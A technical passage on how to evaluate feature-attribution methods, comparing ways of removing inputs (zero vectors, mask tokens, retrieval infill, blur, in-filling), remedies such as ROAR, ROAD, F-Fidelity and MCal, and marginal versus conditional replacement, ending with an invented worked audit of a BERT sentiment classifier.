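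The experiments removed tokens either by deleting them or by retrieval infill, which replaces them with passages from other examples after excluding words that indicate the label. The results show how much the removal method can matter even with a random control, but not how zeroing would rank the attribution methods, because the experiments did not test zero vectors.

| Model, task and attribution method | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with retrieved text |
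|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, e-SNLI, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, e-SNLI, gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, long film reviews, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, e-SNLI, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

For Llama on e-SNLI, attention narrowly beats the gradient method when the test deletes tokens but loses by 41 points when it inserts retrieved text. This is the most extreme case; across 21 comparisons of attention on short texts, the median gap between the removal methods was 1.7 points. Attention's lower score with retrieved text isn't necessarily more accurate, because words from an unrelated example can create a real contradiction between the two sentences in e-SNLI.

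Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method had win rates below 50%, and 14 of these used gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call such attributions anti-faithful and give examples in which the gradient method selected "a" over words like "gorgeous". The count probably overstates the problem, because the formula treats ties as losses. If a tenth of the comparisons were ties, a random attribution would average 45%, and nine of the 18 win rates lie between 45% and 50%. Ties are a less likely explanation for the gradient method's 29.5% win rate with GPT-2 on e-SNLI.

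Ties may also explain a result in the appendix. When the team replaced tokens in GPT-2's input with padding or unknown tokens, attention's win rate on short film reviews fell from 59.8% to about 13%. The team attributes the drop to degenerate output. If these filler tokens made the output the same whichever words remained, every comparison would be a tie and the win rate would be 0%. Counting a tie as half a win would keep the chance level at 50%.

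### What a random control cancels

Basu and Chakraborty say that comparing an attribution with random sets under the same removal cancels out-of-distribution artefacts. That is only partly true. The fall in output after an ablation combines lost information with an artefact of the filler, so

fall for chosen words − fall for random words = difference in lost information + difference in artefacts.

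The random-word control cancels the artefact only if the artefact is the same size for both sets of words. Suppose the loss of information lowers the model's score by 0.30 when the chosen words are removed and by 0.05 when random words are removed, so the correct difference is 0.25. If zeroing lowers the score by a further 0.10 for the chosen words and 0.35 for the random ones, both drops total 0.40, and a useful attribution looks no better than chance.

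In images, such differences can come from the shape of the removed area. Attribution maps tend to select connected regions, while random selection scatters the removed pixels. In the ResNet-50 tests by Balasubramanian and Feizi, filling random squares with the average colour lowered accuracy more than filling the most important squares. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses zeros and noise as fillers and argues that both the distribution of the removed pixels and the information they carry strongly affect how fast the output falls. Moving the attribution mask to a random place would give a control with the same shape.

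A random control also can't decide between two attribution methods. If methods A and B face the same control R, then

(A − R) − (B − R) = A − B,

and the ranking stays as it was. In the linear example, removing one feature at random leaves an average output of 1.05 with zeros and 2.05 with 0.5. The method that ranks a first beats chance with zeros, and its rival beats chance with 0.5. The control confirms a different winner each time.

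The control does show how much a good attribution can improve on random removal. Blücher and colleagues point out that, when the output is a probability, a deletion curve can improve on the random curve by at most the area under the random curve. If random removal brings that area down to 0.10, no attribution method can improve on it by more than 0.10, and differences between methods will be small.

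### Normalised perturbation curves

Scores from different models raise another problem, which arises even when the filler does no harm. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, illustrate it with two linear models of four features, all equal to 1, with zero marking a removed feature:

| Model | Weights | Highest possible score | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
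| Concentrated | 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

The score is the area over the perturbation curve, here the average fall in output over the four removals. For the spread-out model, the best order gives falls of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. A perfect attribution therefore scores 0.75 on this model and 0.90 on the other, only because the other relies on fewer features. Interactions between features also change the range of possible scores. If a model needs just one of two features, as with "brilliant" and "masterpiece", removing the first doesn't reduce the output, so the best possible score is lower.

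Edin and colleagues rescale the score to run from 0 to 1:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible).

The paper's printed formula subtracts the highest score in the numerator, but its algorithm uses the correct form. Suppose an attribution method scores 0.70 on the spread-out model and 0.75 on the concentrated one. The raw score is higher on the concentrated model, but the normalised score is higher on the spread-out model, at 0.80 compared with 0.73.

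Finding the exact limits means trying every order of removal, which for twelve words is 479 million orders. The team therefore also used beam search, which extends only the most promising partial orders at each step. Keeping five orders was enough for most datasets, but news articles needed 1,000. With five orders, a 100-word text took about a minute on one A100 GPU.

On short restaurant and business reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Normalising often changed the order of the models but rarely the order of the attribution methods within a model, as the formula implies. On SST-2, for example, the rank correlation between raw and normalised sufficiency was 0.43 for models and 0.92 for attribution methods, where 1 means an unchanged order. For a single text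 and model, normalising rescales all scores in the same way, so the order of the methods can change only when the experimenter averages over texts with different limits.

The limits also apply only to the filler used to compute them. Edin and colleagues used the mask token, or an end-of-text token for GPT-2, so anyone zeroing embeddings would have to compute new ones. Normalising doesn't correct a ranking that depends on the baseline. In the linear example, the method that ranks *a* first has a raw score of 1.65 with zeros, against 1.50 for the other method. With a baseline of 0.5, the scores are −0.10 and 0.25. In each case these are the highest and lowest possible scores, so normalisation gives the first method 1 with zeros and 0 with 0.5, and gives the other method 0 and 1.

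## Training or calibrating a model for zeroed inputs

Zeros distort an experiment mainly because ordinary training never includes them. An experimenter can keep the zeros and change the model, either by training it on ablated inputs or by correcting its outputs afterwards. Both approaches can remove much of the distortion, but the changed model may no longer rely on the same features as the original.

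### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", as a test for comparing attribution methods. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on intact photographs and compute attributions for every photograph in the training and test sets.
2. In each photograph, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour, which is zero after the usual normalisation.
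3. Train a new network of the same design, from random starting weights, on the altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
5. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five networks each time.

The faster accuracy falls, the better the attribution method. The team included a random ranking and a simple edge detector as controls.

Under the random ranking, replacing 90% of the pixels reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained on images altered in this way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information needed for the task, and the ordinary network failed because it had never learned to use such sparse images.

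On all three image collections, plain gradients and integrated gradients did worse than the random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from several noisy copies of a photograph, did no better. Squaring the gradients before averaging them gave far better results than the random ranking. The experiment took a lot of computation because it involved training five networks on each of 540 altered datasets.

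### When the mask gives away the class

Retraining creates a new problem, because the network can learn to infer the class from the positions of the missing pixels. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the task of telling whether an object is on the left or right of an image.

Suppose each image has only two pixels. The background is 0.5 and the object is 0.9, so the two classes are (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9). A perfect attribution method ranks the object's pixel first, and the experimenter removes it.

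| Filler | Object on the left | Object on the right | Best accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) | 100% |
| Background value | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 50% |

The only pixel left is background, but the model can still tell the class from the position of the zero. Accuracy therefore stays at 100%, and ROAR gives the perfect method the worst possible score. If the removed pixel is filled with the background value instead, accuracy falls to chance, as it should.

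Rong and colleagues describe the effect with an identity from information theory:

class information in the ablated image = information in the remaining pixels + information in the mask − correction.

The correction is the information the mask would add once the ablated image is known. If removed pixels are set to zero, the ablated image already shows the mask, so the correction is 0 and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough to decide between two classes. If they are set to the background value, the two ablated images are identical and the mask would add 1 bit, so the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

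To see how much real masks reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone. On CIFAR-10, which contains ten classes of small photographs, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one trained on the full images. The most revealing masks came from integrated gradients combined with SmoothGrad. When the team replaced removed pixels with the average colour, this method ranked last of four variants if they removed the most important pixels first, but best if they removed the least important first. With a filler that was harder to detect, it ranked best in both tests. Leakage may therefore explain part of SmoothGrad's poor result in ROAR, although this evidence comes from much smaller images.

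The new filler, noisy linear imputation, estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

missing pixel = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) / 6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) / 12 + noise.

If the direct neighbours add up to 2.4 and the diagonal ones to 1.8, the estimate before noise is 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55. When adjacent pixels are missing, their equations depend on each other, so the software solves them together. The noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, prevents a network from detecting exact averages.

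The team calls the test with this filler and no retraining ROAD, for "remove and debias". It departs from the other remedies here by changing the filler and leaving the model alone. Testing one attribution method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for ROAR. Rankings of eight attribution methods also became much more consistent, as these rank correlations show:

| Rankings compared | Average colour | Noisy linear imputation |
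|---|---|---|
| Most and least important first, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least important first, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Consistent rankings can still share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before testing them. Blurring adds no information about the model, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons using ROAR and 78 of 81 using ROAD. This doesn't prove that the tests are wrong, because blurring may also remove noise from a map.

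In another experiment, they removed half of each bird photograph at random and retrained the network. Accuracy was 71.0% when the removed pixels were scattered and 28.2% when they formed one rectangle. Neither mask depends on the model, so a method can score better on ROAR simply because it marks connected regions.

### Attributions that depend on the random seed

Hooker and colleagues argue that retraining is needed to tell whether accuracy fell because information was lost or because the input was unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues find this argument too weak when the aim is to explain one trained model. The prediction changed when the experimenter replaced some features, so the replacement clearly caused the change. The question of how the model would have responded if it had been familiar with the filler is about a different model.

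Hase and colleagues argue, as in the single-word example with the mask token, that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data, but the model's response to an unfamiliar filler depends largely on chance. The response is affected by the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, and by design choices such as the strength of weight decay. They call the resulting attributions "socially misaligned". The same argument applies to comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores.

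One objection to this argument is that the response to zeros is a real property of the trained model, whatever caused it. The seed also affects predictions on ordinary inputs, so zeroed inputs differ only in how much it affects them. But the argument is convincing for claims about what a model learned from its data. An experimenter could check how much this matters in practice by comparing attributions for the same text across models trained with different seeds.

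Hase and colleagues' remedy is counterfactual training:

1. For each text in a training batch, add a copy with the same label.
2. Keep a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the copy's tokens, and replace the others in the way the experiment will, for example with zero vectors.
3. Train on the originals and the copies together.

A copy keeps its label even if it has lost the decisive words, but the model can still learn to be uncertain about it. If 70 of 100 copies that show only "comedy of the summer" are positive, the training loss is lowest when the model gives the positive label a probability of 0.70. With enough data, the output for an ablated text approaches the average for texts that contain the remaining words, which is close to the standard that Covert and colleagues favour.

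The training made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on ablated texts, while accuracy on intact texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The differences between replacements mostly disappeared, though zero vectors and attention masking still differed by 2.23 points with 80% of the tokens removed. Both the training and these tests removed tokens at random, so removing the top-ranked words could still produce texts somewhat unfamiliar to the model.

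Scores for the attributions often got worse. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 to 36.3 points. Hase and colleagues suggest that high scores are easier to reach with unfamiliar inputs, because more sets of words will send the model's confidence to 0 when removed. Or a model trained on sparse texts may learn to rely on more words, so that losing a few matters less. In either case, the lower score doesn't show that LIME explains the new model less well.

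### Fine-tuning a copy for evaluation

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, train a separate copy of the model for the test and limit how much the test removes:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on inputs with random features set to zero, up to a share β of each input.
2. Take the s features that an attribution method ranks highest.
3. Remove a random share α of them, but never more than a share β of the whole input.
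4. Record how much the copy's accuracy falls, averaged over many random draws.

For an input with n features,

number removed = the smaller of α × s and β × n.

With 1,000 pixels, β = 0.1, s = 400 and α = 0.5, the limit reduces the number of pixels the test removes from 200 to 100. This keeps the removed share within the range used in fine-tuning.

The same fine-tuned copy can be used for every attribution method, whereas ROAR trains new networks for each. The masks used in fine-tuning are also random, so their shape is unrelated to the class. In the two-pixel example, fine-tuning would not teach the copy to associate a zero on the left with an object on the left.

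To find out whether a test ranks attributions correctly, Zheng and colleagues made a set with a known order. They took attributions from an established method and added noise to growing shares of them, so the noisiest version should rank last. The table gives the rank correlation between that order and each test's results when the test removes the highest-ranked pixels. A correlation of −1 means the correct order, and 1 means the reverse. GradCAM produces smooth, coarse maps from a late layer of the network.

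| Images and starting attributions | No retraining | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, GradCAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, GradCAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 |

For GradCAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the attributions in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order. Leakage could contribute, since a clean GradCAM region probably reveals more about the class than a noisy one. But the test without retraining also reversed the order, and its network had never learned to infer the class from masks. Noise also scatters the removed pixels, and scattered gaps often do more damage than connected ones. Removing a random share of the top pixels without fine-tuning gave a correlation of 0.20, so fine-tuning accounted for much of the improvement.

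This check assumes that the starting attributions are good. If they were no better than noise, there would be no correct order to recover.

F-Fidelity can also help estimate how many features matter. Suppose exactly 100 pixels matter, the attribution method ranks them first, and the test always removes 50 pixels. If the test picks those 50 at random from the top 100, all of them matter, but if it picks from the top 200, only about 25 do. The drop in accuracy therefore starts to shrink once the test picks from a set larger than the 100 important pixels.

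The method offered little advantage for text, because the test without retraining already ranked the noisy attributions for an LSTM almost perfectly. Zheng and colleagues recommend measuring the original model's accuracy while removing random features, and using the simpler test without retraining if accuracy doesn't drop much.

### Whether the explanation still describes the same model

ROAR and F-Fidelity take attributions from one network and test them on another. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch for ROAR but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. It is harder to draw a conclusion when accuracy doesn't fall.

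Suppose a model has to predict whether z is positive, and its three features mix z with noise n:

x₁ = z + n, x₂ = z − n, x₃ = n.

The original model computes x₁ − x₃, which equals z. For z = 1 and n = −3, the features are −2, 4 and −3, and the output is −2 + 3 = 1. Zeroing x₃ changes the output to −2, which has the wrong sign, so the model depends on x₃. A model retrained without x₃ can compute (x₁ + x₂) / 2 instead, which also gives 1, and accuracy doesn't fall. ROAR would give a poor score to an attribution that ranked x₃ highly, even though that attribution describes the original model correctly.

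The same thing happens in the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR. Only 4 of the 16 features carried information about the label, but all 16 shared a source of noise. When the team removed the other 12 features first, the original linear model quickly lost accuracy, while retrained models lost none until those 12 were gone. The early loss correctly showed what the original model used, since a least-squares model gives the 12 features weight because they help cancel the noise, but Hooker and colleagues treat it as a false alarm. ROAR measures which features are needed to predict the label, and these can differ from the features a particular network uses.

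Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, propose that people deploy the same model they test, which avoids the mismatch. In each training batch, they leave half the texts intact and hide a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in the other half. Across 16 datasets, this didn't lower RoBERTa's accuracy on intact texts, although training took roughly twice as long. With every token hidden, the model did about as well as always guessing the most common class, while ordinary RoBERTa models did worse. They used the mask token, so their results don't cover zero vectors, but similar results from Hase and colleagues suggest that zero vectors would also work.

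A team that is still building its system can answer the objection by deploying the retrained model, but this doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a model already in use. Even if the original and retrained models are about equally accurate, they may use different features, as in the example with three features. The auditor could find some of these differences by comparing the two models' gradients on intact inputs.

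### Correcting the outputs with MCal

MCal, which Sridhar and colleagues published in March 2026, leaves the network's weights unchanged and corrects its logits. If z is the list of logits for m classes,

corrected logits = W × z + b,

where W is an m-by-m table of weights and b is a list of m constants. A model with four classes needs only 20 numbers, and fitting them took at most five seconds in the team's timed runs.

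To fit the correction, the experimenter runs the network on intact inputs and on ablated versions of them. The target for each ablated input is the class that the network predicted for the intact one:

loss = average of −ln(corrected probability of the target class).

Suppose the logit for "tumour" is 3 higher than the logit for "healthy" on an intact brain scan. Black patches change this gap to −1, so the predicted probability of a tumour falls to 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. If the correction adds 3 to the gap, bringing it to 2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

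The loss for one input can also be written as

ln(sum of exp(corrected logits)) − corrected logit of the target class.

The first term is a convex function of the corrected logits, which are linear in W and b apart from a constant, so the loss is convex in W and b. A convex function has no local minimum worse than its global one, so the fit finds the best correction of this form, though a more flexible one might do better.

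Black patches pushed the team's brain-scan classifier from "tumor" to "healthy". Its predictions drifted the same way across many scans, even when the patches avoided the centre, where tumours were most likely to be. After the correction, LIME tended to give less importance to patches at the border of the scan.

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. It often reduced missingness bias, as measured by KL, more than retraining did, although retraining did best on the brain scans. MCal's advantage came from fitting a separate correction for each share of removed features. A single correction for all shares usually did worse than retraining. The team retrained models only on inputs with about half the features removed. Retraining a separate model for each share might have beaten MCal, but it would have taken much more computation.

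The experiments used black patches for images, the placeholder word "UNKWORDS" for text and average values for tables. They didn't use zero vectors for words, so MCal's effect on those remains untested.

### What the correction can hide

For attributions based on logits, MCal can change less than its results on class frequencies suggest. If the same correction applies to the intact input x and the ablated input x′, the leave-one-out scores become

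(W × f(x) + b) − (W × f(x′) + b) = W × (f(x) − f(x′)),

where f gives the logits. The constants cancel, and the new scores are weighted mixtures of the old scores for the different classes. If the correction only shifts the logits, the attributions don't change at all. Scores based on probabilities can change considerably, because the constants no longer cancel.

MCal's loss function limits how much it learns to ignore real losses of evidence, even though its target is the intact prediction. If the ablated logits carry no information and the network called 60% of the intact scans "tumour", the loss is lowest when the corrected probability of a tumour is 0.60 rather than 1.

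The greater risk is fitting the correction on random patches and then applying it to a region chosen for its importance. In the example above, the intact scan has a tumour probability of 0.95. Suppose hiding an irrelevant area changes the logit gap to −1, and hiding the tumour changes it to −2.5. The correction adds 3 to both gaps.

| Hidden area | Probability before correction | Score | Probability after correction | Score |
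|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant area | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Tumour | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

The correction makes the tumour stand out more: its score is now nearly five times that of the irrelevant area, up from 1.3 times. But the corrected model still predicts a tumour when the tumour is hidden. That prediction may be reasonable when part of the scan is missing, if most patients in the data had a tumour. However, someone testing whether the network needed the hidden pixels could wrongly conclude that it didn't.

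The team's results don't rule out this problem. The corrected models were more accurate at every share of removed features, but those features were chosen at random. The KL score improves when predictions return to the original class frequencies, whether or not the visible evidence supports each prediction. Sridhar and colleagues also treat a smaller fall in confidence after removing the top-ranked features as a sign of robustness. That fall is the comprehensiveness score, for which a larger value usually counts as better. A smaller fall could mean that MCal removed an artefact or hid a real loss of evidence.

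Scans with labelled tumours would allow a direct test of a correction. The experimenter could hide either the tumour or an irrelevant area of the same size and shape. A good correction should restore the original prediction when the irrelevant area is hidden. When the tumour is hidden, it should leave the predicted probability of a tumour no higher than the share of scans in the data that show one.

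## Choosing a removal method and reporting the experiment

Retraining and calibration adapt the model to the filler. An auditor who has to explain a model without changing it can only choose the filler, and that choice depends on the question the auditor wants to answer.

Suppose a model estimates the risk that a loan applicant will default. Setting the applicant's income to zero shows how the model's estimate changes when the applicant has no income. It doesn't show what the model would predict if the income were unknown, because an unknown income is probably not zero, and the applicant's job and address give some idea of what it is. Researchers use "removing income" to describe both setting it to zero and treating it as unknown.

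### Fixed, marginal and conditional replacement

Lin, Covert and Lee, in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, use one formula for three common ways of removing features. Write v for the visible features and h for values put in place of the hidden ones. The experimenter draws h from some distribution and averages the outputs:

- **Fixed replacement:** f(v, b), where b is always the same value.
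- **Marginal replacement:** average of f(v, h), with h drawn from p(h), the values found in the data as a whole.
- **Conditional replacement:** average of f(v, h), with h drawn from p(h | v), the values found in cases that share the visible features.

Zeroing replaces every removed input with the same fixed value. In the loan example, marginal replacement swaps the applicant's income for the incomes of randomly chosen applicants, and conditional replacement uses the incomes of applicants with the same job and address. Input marginalisation applies conditional replacement to text, using BERT to estimate the probabilities of the replacement words.

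For example, suppose a model gives a review 2 points if it contains "great" and 1 point if it contains "masterpiece". Each word occurs in half of all reviews, and 90% of the reviews that contain one also contain the other. The experimenter takes a review with both words, which gets 3 points, and hides whether it contains "great".

| Replacement | Average output | Score of "great" |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, "great" absent | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 |
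| Marginal | 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 | 1 |
| Conditional | 0.9 × 2 + 1 = 2.8 | 0.2 |

All three scores are correct. The word "great" adds 2 points to the formula, but anyone who has seen "masterpiece" can already guess that "great" is there too, so confirming this adds only 0.2.

Fixed replacement takes one run of the model per ablation, while the other two methods take one run for each sampled value. Conditional replacement also requires a model of the data. For tabular data, *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) approximates conditional replacement with little computation by drawing replacements from the most similar rows of the training data. Similarity is measured using only the two features most correlated with the hidden one.

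### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal replacement. They distinguish an applicant's real income from the number that enters the program. An experimenter can change that number without changing anything about the applicant, and only the numbers that enter the program cause its output. Changing some of these numbers gives no information about the others, so the others should keep their usual distribution. Conditional replacement adds relationships that exist among applicants but not in the program, so it can credit a feature the program never reads, as in the earlier example of two features that are always equal.

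This can't happen in a leave-one-out experiment, because hiding a single feature that the model ignores leaves the output unchanged under all three kinds of replacement. The dispute therefore matters most for methods that hide several features together, such as Shapley values, RISE, and deletion and insertion curves.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) defends conditional replacement because marginal replacement joins parts of unrelated examples, such as half of one handwritten digit and half of another, and the model may respond erratically to such inputs. Frye and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value. In the outliers, the first five readings were centred on the opposite value. A detector identified every outlier, so a correct explanation should give those five features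 the highest scores. With marginal replacement, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two-thirds failed at the highest, because mixing examples created new outliers that distorted the scores. Conditional replacement failed far less often. However, Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of the data, which is rarely possible in practice.

They also trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to depend less on the person's sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people. With marginal replacement, the new network's score for sex fell to zero, while conditional replacement gave similar explanations for both networks. The zero score is correct in that changing the entry for sex no longer affects the output. But an investigator looking for discrimination also needs to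 know whether the network gets the same information from related features, and the conditional score is evidence that it does.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice of removal method depends on the purpose. They illustrated being true to the model with loan data. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal or conditional Shapley values, then replaced up to ten features with their averages, starting with the highest ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed because the model was linear and both the marginal Shapley values and the test compared each feature with its average.

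Chen and colleagues' other example is a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use only one gene from a group of correlated ones. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they spread credit across each group. This would help a biologist choose genes for further tests, since which gene the model uses from a group may be arbitrary. Marginal scores also recovered more of the genes when Chen and colleagues used a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, so changing the model can also help.

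In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) criticize both sides of the dispute. They propose changing the inputs directly, as in marginal replacement, but running the model only on realistic inputs. Sarpong and Commey still list the dispute as open in 2026, and note that someone also has to validate the model that generates the realistic replacements.

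Lin and colleagues show that each approach is stable in a different way. If the model's output changes by at most L per unit of change in the input, the ablated output obeys the same limit with fixed or marginal replacement. With conditional replacement the limit rises to

L + 2BM,

where B is the largest possible size of the output and M measures how quickly the distribution of the hidden values shifts as the visible ones change. Explanations of two nearly identical inputs can therefore differ more. On the other hand, two models that agree on every realistic input always get the same conditional explanation. With zeros they may not, because their outputs can differ on the ablated inputs.

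Some feature rankings remain unstable even with conditional replacement. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two strongly correlated features affect the outcome equally, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders.

### Mean colour, blur, noise and in-filling

For images, setting a pixel to zero after the usual normalisation gives it the average colour. The main alternatives are blurring the region, filling it with random noise, or using a generative model to fill it in to match its surroundings. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) compared all four methods in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*. They outlined the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, filled the outlined area with each method, and measured how often the classifier Inception-v3 still gave the right class. Its accuracy on the intact photographs was 92.3%.

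| Filler | Accuracy | What can remain | What the filler can add | Cost per ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 26.4% | Colours and large shapes | Unusual smoothness | One run |
| Average colour | 13.3% | The outline | A flat patch with edges | One run |
| In-filling | 8.9% | Anything the surroundings imply | Invented objects or textures | One run of each model, more if averaging |
| Noise | 4.4% | The outline | A fine, unnatural texture | One run, more if averaging |

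Lower accuracy doesn't always mean a better removal method. The background may suggest a species, so a classifier that had lost only the bird could still be right sometimes. Noise may have given the lowest accuracy because it removed the most information or because its texture disturbed the network.

Blur leaves a lot of information behind. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire photographs, the average probability of the correct class was still 0.32. An average insertion curve for those images would therefore start at 0.32, before any pixels were restored. Covert and colleagues point out that blurring can't remove large, smooth objects such as mountains. A wider blur removes more information but makes the blurred area look more like a flat patch.

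In-filling also improved the attributions. With a sliding grey patch, the area under the deletion curve on ImageNet was 0.200, barely better than 0.208 for random attributions. Filling the patch realistically lowered it to 0.177. For LIME, in-filling lowered the area from 0.136 to 0.117. The deletion test set pixels to zero, which favored the grey versions because their filler matched the test's. The improvement is therefore more convincing than it would be if the test had also used in-filling.

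However, the generative model may paint back what the experimenter removed, as in the earlier example of the husky in the snow. In a photograph of a freight car, a grey patch over part of the car lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.83 to 0.39. When the generative model filled in the same area instead, it completed the car, and the probability fell less. The hidden part then gets a low score because the model could infer it from the visible part, but the classifier may still have used the hidden part. More realistic generative models than the one in this 2019 study would probably make the problem worse, because they would complete the car more accurately.

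In-filling can also spread evidence to other parts of the image. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept only the bird in some photographs and had the generative model fill in the background, it sometimes copied feathers and beaks there. They raise this as an objection to an earlier method by Chang, Creager and colleagues. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* describes that method, which looks for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the classifier's answer when the generative model fills in the rest. If the set contains only the object, the generative model has to fill in the whole background.

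Chang and colleagues want explanations based on plausible alternatives, such as how the classifier would have labelled a scan if part of it had been its usual colour. This is a good reason to use in-filling, which can also show that an object's surroundings matter to the classifier. In a photograph of a tench, the method in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* highlights part of the net around the fish, which a competing method missed.

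An experimenter can count how often the removed object returns in a sample of the in-filled images. If it returns often, hiding a larger region should help. In-filling time may limit how many regions they can test. The generative model took about 0.2 seconds per image on one graphics card, and the sliding patch had 4,356 positions, so in-filling for a single photograph takes nearly 15 minutes, not including the time to run the classifier.

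### Which replacement to use

The table combines these considerations with the earlier results for each kind of model. The middle column is for questions about what the model does when the input changes, and the right column is for questions about missing information.

| Model | Effect of a particular change | Prediction with the feature unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional or recurrent text model, padded with zero vectors | Another word, or a zero vector | Zero vector, checked by cutting the word out |
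| BERT-like model | Another word | Mask token or attention masking |
| Autoregressive language model | Another word | No settled choice; compare attention masking with plausible words |
| Convolutional image model | A stated colour or another object | Layer masking or in-filling |
| Vision transformer | A stated colour, filling whole patches | Token dropping |
| Any model reachable only through an interface | An edited text or image | Average over several plausible words or in-filled images |

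Zero vectors are easiest to defend for the case in the table's first row, because the model's training inputs included them as padding. But padding normally comes at the beginning or end of a text, so a zero vector between two words is still somewhat unusual, and the table therefore adds a check.

For an autoregressive model, a zero vector is a reasonable second method because it did less damage than the padding token in most of the models Liu and colleagues tested. The experimenter should leave the start token intact.

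Someone who can use a model only through an interface can't zero an embedding or change an attention mask. They can still paint a region black or grey, but the service may resize or normalise the image afterwards, so they may not know what pixel values the network receives. If the service returns answers without probabilities, they can send each version many times and count the answers, provided the answers vary. If they have only a record of past predictions and can't send new inputs, no method in the table will work. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates attributions from such records, but those attributions can only be true to the data.

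Testing which features a task requires means retraining the model rather than using any of these replacements. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) uses retraining to test its feature rankings.

### A worked audit

The following example uses invented numbers. A BERT classifier gives a 40-word film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. An auditor wants to know whether the prediction depends on the word "smartest", which they chose before running any tests. BERT's tokeniser keeps this word as one token.

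The auditor first zeroes the embeddings of all 40 words, leaving the special tokens intact. They then zero "smartest" alone. As a control, they zero each of the review's 30 other single-token words, one at a time. Finally, they repeat all these steps using the mask token instead of zeros.

| Measurement | Zero vector | Mask token |
|---|---|---|
| Output with every word replaced | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Average drop for the 30 other words | 0.12 | 0.02 |
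| Smallest and largest drop among them | 0.04 and 0.21 | −0.03 and 0.08 |
| Drop for "smartest" | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Drop for "smartest" minus the average | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Half of the training reviews were positive, so a model without any information should give a probability of about 0.50. The mask token comes close, but the all-zero text gets 0.72, so zeros aren't neutral for this model. The auditor can't use the 0.72 to correct the other results, because a text made entirely of zeros raises the output, while a single zero among real words usually lowers it.

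The average drop of 0.12 is the more useful warning. Zeroing almost any word, including "the" and "of", makes the model less confident, so without the control the auditor might have reported that "smartest" contributed 0.30.

With either filler, removing "smartest" still causes a larger drop than removing any of the 30 other words. If "smartest" were no different from the others, the probability of it ranking first would be 1 in 31, or about 0.03. The second filler adds some support but isn't an independent test, because both fillers replace the same word in the same review.

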